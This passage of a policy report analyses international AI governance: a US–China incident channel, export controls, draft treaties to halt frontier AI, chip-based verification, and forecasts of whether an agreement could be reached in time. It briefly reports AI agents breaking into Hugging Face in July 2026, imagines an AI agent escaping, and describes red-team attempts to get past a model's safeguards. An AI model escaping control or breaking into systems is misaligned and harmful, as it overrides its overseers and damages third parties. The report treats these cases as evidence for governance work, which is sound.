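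A crisis channel is also of little use if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call even though the telephone link was working. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) identify regular use before an emergency as the most likely remedy. Low-stakes test messages would require little from either government and would provide the first good evidence that the channel exists.

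A channel between only the US and China would also leave out most potential victims. Even if it worked perfectly, it would not have alerted the Australian government to the June breach of the country's health database.

### What governments did alone

National governments have moved much faster when they already had the legal power to act. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode, which lasted nineteen days, about a seventh of the time between the Beijing summit and the September agreement.

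On 16 November the department announced tighter rules on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The rules took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Legislation can be as slow as treaty negotiations. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies can act faster by making voluntary commitments, and in September 2026 they signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House. The 2023 White House commitments have a mixed record, which is a reason to wait for evidence of what the companies do before giving the new agreement much credit.

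| Step | Governments | Time | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 5 months from the summit's announcement | A shared statement of concern |
| G7 code of conduct | The G7 members | 5 months from the start of talks | A voluntary code, with no reporting system for another 15 months |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | 6 months from declared intention to first meeting | Joint tests |
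| US–China incident channel | 2 | 4 months from agreeing to talk | A promise to set up a channel |
| US chip rule | 1 | 3 days from announcement to effect | Binding licence requirements |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 27 countries, through EU institutions | 51 months from proposal to application | Binding law |

The four international steps took between four and six months, whether two governments took part or 28. This is consistent with the finding that trade talks take longer with more parties, because trade negotiators have to divide real costs and most signatories at Bletchley had none to divide. For modest promises, the number of governments seems to matter little below about thirty. It probably matters more at the scale of the UN, whose members took eleven months just to settle the terms of an advisory panel. The three days for the chip rule understate the time it took, since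 officials had to draft the rule before they announced it, but the decision needed no other government's consent.

### How far a national rule reaches

The American government can act against a Chinese developer indirectly, through the chips the developer needs. American companies design the most advanced chips, so the government can attach conditions that still apply when the chips are used in another country's data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. No international body has had a comparable effect on a frontier developer.

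Chip controls can slow down a developer such as Moonshot, but they do not require it to test a model before release or report an accident, and they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Each time the United States uses them, it also gives China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, chip controls will continue to give the United States leverage for some time.

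The controls may also make cooperation harder. A Chinese negotiator may think that a government that talks about shared risks while restricting chips wants both safety and dominance, which is how Soviet leaders read the Baruch Plan. Bessent insists that the agreement on military AI has nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

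National action has a different weakness when a government acts against a domestic company. The US government could stop Anthropic within days, but it could also reverse course within weeks, and foreign governments had no say in either decision. A country whose hospitals or banks relied on a withdrawn model would have to manage without it. An order to an American company also would not restrain its competitors in China, so a government that fears falling behind may hesitate to give one.

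Some national rules could help an international warning channel more than another summit would. A government can only warn others about incidents it knows of, and the companies usually know first. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within fifteen days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state senator Jerry McNerney told 玉渊谭天 that California could try out cooperation with China while the federal government moves more slowly. But fifteen days is a long time to wait if an AI agent has escaped, and the federal government could not warn China until California had passed the report on.

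## Design studies: what proposed AI treaties and agencies would need

No government has yet bound itself to let foreign inspectors into its frontier AI developers' data centres. Researchers have designed institutions that would require this, and some designs specify how many hours a government could keep inspectors waiting. A design study can show which parts an institution needs, whether they would work together, and how long they would take to build, but not that governments would accept the result, because the designers did not have to negotiate the terms with anyone.

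### Four models from 2023

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), the source of much of the later debate, describes four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence on advanced AI, much as the IPCC does for climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would bring advanced systems to countries that companies serve poorly. An AI Safety Project, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to work on safety together.

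The Governance Organization is the only one of these whose main job would be to make and monitor rules, and Ho and colleagues doubted that it could keep up. They noted that international standard-setting is slow, while models that led the field a year earlier are already outdated and widely available. They suggested that the organisation work with faster expert bodies, and that a small group of frontier states deal with urgent risks first. If a small group starts alone, countries that had no part in writing the rules may be harder to enlist later.

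The UN's scientific panel now does much of the job proposed for the Commission. No existing body resembles the Governance Organization. The network of national testing institutes comes closest, but it cannot require anyone to use its methods.

### An agency built on chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a path from national to international rules. National governments would require developers to report large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, open data centres to audits and pass safety tests before release. An International AI Agency would harmonise these rules and check that countries applied them. A Secure Chips Agreement would stop countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also train the largest models in a joint public–private project, and might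 later seek agreements with adversaries.

The proposals all offer access to chips as the incentive. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each item that nuclear exporters control, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. A few governments could therefore decide who gets the chips.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield agrees that a finished model is intangible but argues that its training is not. If past growth continued, a single training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

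That answer depends on Belfield's main assumption that progress will keep coming largely from more computing power. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less appealing if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, broke this link. The assumption must also hold throughout construction, which Belfield expects to take "years or decades". Inference-time scaling and distillation have already weakened the link between training compute and ability.

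The early steps went roughly as planned, with national institutes testing new models and forming a network. In Belfield's plan, the AI summits would then turn shared testing practice into agreed safeguards, but the summits in Paris and New Delhi shifted to access and development.

### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) responds to the worry that AI could become dangerous within years, too soon for a plan that takes decades to be of much use. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers will build superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, before they learn to make it safe. Their draft of fifteen articles would halt progress first and use the time, possibly decades,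 to solve the safety problems.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need both the United States and China to join. The two countries would form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other powers, and a technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues think if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the draft aims at worldwide membership. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them.

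The draft measures computing capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip that was common in data centres in 2025. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with inspectors' approval, using listed methods |
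| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or chips more efficient | Banned or supervised |

Many existing models already exceed the ban's threshold. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them heavily.

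The limit on clusters follows from the limits on training. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at low precision. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would perform 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a cluster just under the limit could run small experiments but would struggle to reach the banned size in secret.

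This calculation would no longer hold if algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take a ninth as many, and sixteen H100s could train it in 81 days. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same chips could train it in nine days after two years. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, though its designers admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They point to American law on nuclear secrets, which since 1946 has treated weapons data as restricted from the moment anyone creates it.

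### Checking and punishing

Under the draft, each member would have 120 days to move its large clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, which it would update every 90 days. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing before it started. The technical body would coordinate any interviews of researchers by American and Chinese officials, and members would offer whistleblowers asylum. If the council called for an inspection of a suspected site, the host government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

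The procedure has a serious gap because such an inspection needs a consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving both everything the technical body learns. A veto would also look suspicious.

A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to surrender chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would not need the council's prior approval, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

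This threat is much more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power. The American and Chinese governments both know that a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a war. Between these two, the most important members, the draft therefore depends on each believing that superintelligence would be worse than such a war, or at least that the other side believes it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger as they do.

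### What the draft says must start now

Scher and colleagues list preparations that governments could begin without any agreement. They recommend locating AI chips, funding research on secure chips, recruiting and training people to monitor AI, and setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials. They also advise against building secret data centres, which would make every later promise harder to check.

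The draft also outlines a six-stage path. The second stage includes secure communication channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments promised an incident channel in September 2026. The third stage is for negotiating and testing the limits, and the full agreement comes only in the fourth.

In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to do much of the work of building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, METR tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI. If METR is right, an agreement signed today would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues warn would require much more invasive checks.

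### Which checks exist today

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and that nobody has large amounts of undeclared computing. The paper identifies six largely independent ways to do both: security features inside chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

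*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) confirms that physical inspection is possible now. Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate for the most secure controls inside chips, by Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute.

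| Method | How it works | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now, but labour-intensive |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff reveal hidden projects | Little preparation needed, effectiveness unclear |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can run a model but cannot train one efficiently | Small changes to existing technology, with physical access |
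| Chip register | Owners report where chips are and who buys them | Under a year |
| Add-on security processor | A sealed device beside the chip enforces the rules and can disable the chip if anyone tampers with it | One to two years to develop, about one more to produce and fit |
| Secure location reporting inside new chips | The chip answers timed signals from servers, and the delay shows roughly where it is | At least two years, then more than a year to replace much of the existing stock |
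| Controls inside chips that can resist a state | The chip itself limits or reports its use | Two to five years to develop, then time to replace or refit chips |

The periods Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 run from the day someone starts and funds the work, so a project that needs two years is not finishing about now. A year after those estimates, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on controls inside chips and repeated the estimate of two to five years. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offered only a schematic design for a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later compare the record with the declared work.

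If governments began serious work on add-on processors in January 2027, the processors could be in place between early 2029 and early 2030. That would be soon enough for a treaty between two states if it took 42 months, the estimate derived earlier from trade and investment data. An agreement reached within a few months in an emergency would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies instead.

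A government that wants an agreement soon must be ready to show its rival more, because nobody has finished the devices that would protect its secrets. Scher and Thiergart stress that more physical access can often replace missing technology, but access is what rival governments least want to give, for the reasons in Coe and Vaynman's model.

The three methods that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) can provide some assurance in the meantime. If each has a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. On the same assumptions, all six methods together would reach 95 per cent. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needed a 62 per cent chance of detecting a slower cheat and an 86 per cent chance of detecting a faster one, so the three methods would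 be enough only in the slower case. The true figure would probably be lower than 78 per cent, since a state that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

### How small a cluster inspectors can find

Baker and colleagues are hopeful about overseeing thousands of chips that run for months. The draft agreement sets its limit at sixteen chips, which is far harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use, but that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and official sales records would not show these chips.

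The proposal's schedule reflects the difficulty. The main text gives members 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit. An appendix staggers registration by size, with clusters of 10,000 chips registered on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth day, 100 by the hundredth, and sixteen only in the second year. The slower schedule is more believable, and it puts the most urgent cases first, because a cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a training run of the banned size in little more than a day.

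Research is harder to check than chips because a new algorithm doesn't draw power that inspectors could detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers the research half of the draft but leaves open where the line between allowed and banned research should run. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so inspectors could plausibly interview most of the essential staff. Interviews will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might talk.

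### Why a pause gets harder to police

A pause on training does not stop factories from making chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects an agreement between a leading country and a follower. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier, so the other country has less time to respond.

As an invented example, suppose a secret project would need twelve months at the start of the pause, and the other side would need eight months to detect it and react. If the secret project's computing power doubles every year, the twelve months shrink to eight after seven months of the pause. From then on, the secret project could finish before the other side reacts.

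In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains possible until month 18.9. The decimal comes from the model's arithmetic and doesn't indicate how precisely anyone can know the real date. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it is a good argument for the draft agreement's clause letting the council cap yearly chip production. Gan also offers some reassurance to the leader, which would keep its lead during a pause for longer than the size of the gap suggests, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes.

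### Keeping the rules current

Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could immediately change a training limit, the permitted cluster size or the boundary of restricted research in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This power goes further than the ozone treaty's adjustment clause because it covers what the parties measure as well as how much they allow. The arrangement seems plausible for a council of two countries, but unlikely for one with twenty that each hold a veto.

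Governments will also ask how the limits would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None had criteria for deciding when its purpose had been achieved and the whole treaty could end. Some ran for a fixed term, and most had rules only for how a single member could leave.

The best tests of safety are the hardest to apply. A fixed end date for limits on AI is easy to verify but unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is what matters, but governments could argue about it indefinitely. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours on an AI system's safeguards, and no one got past them in every one of the ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that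 made the first test its condition for lifting the limits would have lifted them too early.

Finke therefore recommends deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose these conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

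Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on how fast companies build data centres. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a site for them. Members would want to be free to respond before the site was finished. The fastest planned one-gigawatt site would take twelve months to build, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. Four months is fairly short for a treaty notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would remove the right to withdraw if no outsider could catch up.

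Scher and colleagues worry more about members leaving to race for more powerful AI. They would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A government intent on racing would be unlikely to do this willingly, so the rule would work only if other states were ready to enforce it. Finke's shorter notice period is easier for a state to accept but gives the others little time to react.

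Finke's plan would let one government end the limits by refusing to extend them, while the draft agreement, which has no end date, would let one council member keep the limits by refusing to relax them. States would probably accept Finke's version sooner, especially since agreements with an expiry date have taken half as long to negotiate as those without one. But five years is too long for a pause without limits on chips if Gan's example is even roughly right, and too short if the safety problems are as hard as Scher and colleagues believe.

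### AI agents that follow treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into the AI agents that governments will increasingly use for trade, intelligence and military planning. Developers would design these agents to obey their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. For example, if two states had promised not to attack each other's power grids, an agent told to plan such an attack would refuse.

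AI agents that reliably refuse to break a treaty could let states trust each other with less intrusive monitoring, because a rival would have less need to watch every order the agents receive. Agents that applied the treaty in good faith would also refuse to exploit loopholes. And since the agents would work from the treaty's text, a revised rule could take effect as soon as developers had updated and retested them, rather than after each official had learned it.

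The proposal's supporters concede that it faces unsolved technical, legal and political problems. States would have to agree on how an agent should interpret a vague clause and who is responsible if it misinterprets one. Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably make the models of 2024 refuse to violate international agreements after a few years of research and substantial effort. For much more capable systems, they thought this might be as hard as the general problem of making AI do what people intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 show that developers cannot yet rely on their own systems to stay within much simpler limits.

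Even a perfect treaty-following agent would not remove the need for inspectors. A government could show its rival such an agent and secretly use a different one, and the rival could rule this out only by checking which models were running on which chips. Those checks would require the same registers, inspections and secure devices as any other agreement on frontier AI.

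## Forecasts and simulations: can an agreement come in time?

To estimate the chance that an agreement will come in time, an analyst must estimate how likely the main governments are to negotiate seriously and how likely they are to finish before it is too late.

P(agreement in time) = P(serious talks start) × P(T ≤ W)

Here T is the time from the first serious alarm to a signed agreement, and W is the length of the window. The second probability assumes that the talks start.

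In 2023 a researcher on US–China agreements posted estimates on an online forum of how likely the two countries were to agree on limits to advanced AI and how long it would take. The agreement would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with aims its developers did not intend, and would back the ban with inspections and export controls on chips. The estimates start from the point when officials and the public in both countries are worried enough for drastic measures to become possible. After that point, the researcher gave a 40 per cent chance of serious talks that would succeed if no disaster came first. The agreement would be signed about four years after the same point, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

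The researcher pictured these times as roughly lognormal, a curve on which taking half as long as the middle estimate is as likely as taking twice as long. With a middle value of four years and that range, the chance of signing within W years is

P(T ≤ W) = Φ[ln(W / 4) / 0.42]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives about 25 per cent for a window of three years and 5 per cent for two. Multiplied by the 40 per cent chance of talks, the chance of an agreement in time is 10 per cent for three years and 2 per cent for two.

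### What the estimate counts

The researcher got the 40 per cent by multiplying two estimates, a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would settle on the terms they wanted and a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would then begin. Both estimates came from introspection, because the researcher could find no data on how many proposed agreements governments conclude. Both assume that advocates push hard for the agreement.

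The four years have more evidence behind them. The researcher took a weighted average of five reference classes:

| Past agreements | Weight | Average time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on the main categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Inspection agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 |
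| Agreements among many states since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| The part of that group that concerned security and began with a great power's proposal | 30% | 3.2 |

The average is 4.5 years, which the researcher cut to four on the reasoning that frightened leaders would hurry. The inspection agreements account for 1.9 of the 4.5 years, and they are the weakest comparison. Their figure covers the time from the day a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the day its inspection agreement took effect, which is not the same as negotiating time. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years. The last two classes also overlap, which makes the evidence look broader than it is.

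All five classes include only agreements that states concluded, and the first has had no recent additions. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that treaties like those between the old superpowers can work among three nuclear peers, though it sees more room for agreements on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan 2026) rates AI as less favourable for coordination than past arms control successes on most of eight dimensions. A computer has checked the arithmetic of the paper's index, but the underlying ratings are one person's judgement. Both papers are reasons to treat 3.4 years as optimistic for a new treaty between rivals.

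The 10 per cent estimate also applies only if there is an alarm. A follow-up forum report, also from 2023, put the chance of such an alarm among officials by 2026 at 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives 6 per cent. The researcher also gave a 70 per cent chance that governments would mostly be following the agreement within six months of signing it. If the limits have to be working within three years of the alarm, the original 10 per cent falls to roughly 5 per cent.

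The estimate is more than three years old. Since then, the two governments have agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, which makes serious talks somewhat more likely. But faster progress in AI has probably shortened the time left to reach an agreement.

### Changing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Signed within two years | Signed within three years |
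|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 2% | 10% |
| Serious talks are certain | 5% | 25% |
| Talks fail as often as American and Canadian trade talks (46%) | 1% | 5% |
| Middle estimate of 3.3 years, without the inspection agreements | 5% | 16% |
| Middle estimate of four years, but a range of one to sixteen | 8% | 15% |
| Middle estimate of two years, with a range of one to four | 20% | 33% |

If the window is two years, guaranteeing that talks happen raises the chance of an agreement in time only from 2 to 5 per cent, while halving the time talks take raises it to 20. Drafting texts and building verification tools in advance (some tools need years) would then do more good than persuading reluctant governments to attend. If the window is eight years, guaranteeing talks helps more, raising the chance from 38 to 95 per cent, while halving their length raises it only to 40.

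Greater uncertainty about timing also raises the estimated chance of an early agreement, because a wider curve assigns more probability to short negotiating times. The original curve puts the chance of signing within a year at one in two thousand. That seems too low, given that states needed only five months after Chernobyl to adopt a convention, though that convention required very little of them.

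### When the window might close

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes detailed scenarios, has the shortest timelines among prominent forecasters of AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

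They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work give mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives February 2027.

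The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company over a short period. The full model had also just performed badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report.

The group publishes its errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to 75. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.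 Such forecasts are useful for planning, but they can move so much within a year that a government should not build a timetable around an exact date.

Suppose the window closes at the end of 2027, about thirteen months from now, and the alarm has already sounded. On the original curve, the chance of an agreement in that time is 0.04 per cent. If AI advances at 65 per cent of the forecast pace, the window is twenty months and the chance is still below 1 per cent. The wider curve, with a range of one to sixteen years, gives 2.4 per cent for thirteen months, about sixty times the first figure. There is not enough data on emergency negotiations to choose between the curves, so the formula is least reliable for very short windows.

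States could still usefully agree to report incidents or restrict later systems after someone builds an advanced AI system that can do AI research. But Lifland and colleagues warn that companies may use such a system to build its successors before anyone knows how to align it, and that China could probably steal the training recipe. An agreement to prevent either would have to be in place before the system is built.

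Other forecasters expect slower change. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* reports that the experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast they will come. If negotiators had fourteen years, almost any serious negotiation would finish in time, and the chance of an agreement would be close to the 40 per cent chance of talks. But slow progress might also mean that no alarm ever comes, which would make talks less likely.

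An analyst who cannot decide between the fast and slow forecasts should work out the chance of an agreement in time under each and average the two chances, rather than average the dates. If the window is equally likely to be thirteen months or five years, the original estimate gives an overall chance of 14 per cent, nearly all of it from the five-year case. Using the average window of about three years would give 10 or 11 per cent.

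The window for an agreement can also shrink after talks begin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will speed up research far more than it speeds up institutions, which depend on human attention and fixed schedules. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Even doubling the pace turns a six-year window for a treaty into a three-year one and cuts the chance of an agreement in time from 33 per cent to 10 per cent. AI tools for bargaining and drafting could recover some of that time, but they would not shorten a ratification vote.

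### Surveys and forecasting questions

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, surveyed experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and received 362 responses. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow common rules with enforcement. The average answer was 32, and more than 80 per cent answered below 50.

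A respondent could give a score of 32 while being certain that there will be several weak agreements and no strong one, so the score is not a 32 per cent chance of a treaty. The answers about causes are more useful here. More than 70 per cent of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, and a plurality thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely trigger for a binding agreement among many countries. Both answers are consistent with a path in which alarm leads the United States and China to agree first and other countries join later.

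The respondents came from the council's own network. Among those who gave their details, 41 per cent were 65 or older, 84 per cent were based in North America, and 3 per cent were based in East Asia and the Pacific. The survey is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese officials would accept. It also closed before the July attack on Hugging Face and the September talks.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, asks more precise questions. In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty before 2030 to control or monitor AI development (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* reports that by October the estimate had fallen to 26 per cent, with 26 forecasters. The estimated chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty before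 2030 was 16 per cent, down from 19 per cent in July (*Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*, 2024).

The ten-point gap between signing and being party is a reasonable allowance for ratification. For the same period of a little over four years, the formula gives 22 per cent, close to the crowd's 26. But the formula assumes that an alarm has already happened and that the treaty restricts training, whereas the Metaculus question would also count a treaty that only monitors development. The crowd was therefore probably more pessimistic about real limits than the forum researcher.

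Two narrower questions show how much forecasts depend on how the question is defined and who answers it. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that the United States would sign a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. A play-money market, *Will there be an international moratorium*, gave a 23 per cent chance of an enforced halt to frontier AI before 2034. That is almost the same as the 25 per cent Metaculus gave to any US–China treaty before 2035, although a halt would require far more of governments. About nine people had traded in the market, so its estimate deserves very little weight.

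### Exercises and scenarios

A policy exercise might show how negotiators behave when time is short, which surveys cannot, because its players have to respond to each other's moves. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an exercise that the research institute CSIS ran for members of the US Congress in July 2026. The players weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. They practiced for the kind of emergency an incident channel is meant for, but they did not negotiate a treaty with a Chinese team.

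The AI Pathways workshop addressed cooperation more directly. Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how fast AI developed and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts then named the developments most likely to lead to each scenario, and professional forecasters supplied probabilities. This method can identify early signs of cooperation, but it does not estimate how long a negotiation would take.

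*AI 2040*, a written scenario from the AI Futures Project that drew partly on tabletop exercises, describes a US–China deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The project presents the deal as a recommendation, not as its best guess about the future. It also recommends "scenario scrutiny" for every policy proposal, which means writing out in detail a plausible course of events in which the proposal succeeds. This is a good way to find missing steps, but it doesn't show how likely the proposal is to succeed, because a story can be plausible at each step and still be very unlikely as a whole. If ten independent steps each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 35 per cent.

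Critics most doubt that the United States and China would agree to the bargain at all. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the scenario attracts China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. If that is right, success depends on whether any terms are acceptable to both sides, and faster diplomacy would not help.

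An exercise could test this by giving many pairs of teams the same draft treaty and different deadlines, and recording which pairs signed and what they gave up. Even a large exercise would leave the signing rate uncertain. If six of twenty pairs signed in time, the true signing rate for such players could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent. The players would have no legislature, army or voters to answer to, so the rate for real governments would probably be lower.

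### Stating a forecast that can be checked

A forecast about a treaty means little unless it specifies the actors, the level of ambition and the date. *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) is clear about the level of ambition. Just before the September summit, it called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks possible. The announced dialogue and incident channel fit that forecast.

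The forecaster should also state what would happen without the agreement. Suppose a company has a 60 per cent chance of testing its next model for dangerous abilities without a treaty and a 75 per cent chance with one. The treaty's effect is then 15 percentage points, even if every signatory complies.

The meaning of a forecast depends on how the survey question was worded. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23 per cent. The institute revised its report.

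Estimating the probability from several reference classes is safer than relying on one. The averages in the forum estimate range from 2.9 to 9.4 years, so a forecaster who reported only the class that suited their argument could make a treaty look either easy or hopeless. A numerical probability is also better than a word such as "possible", which could mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent.

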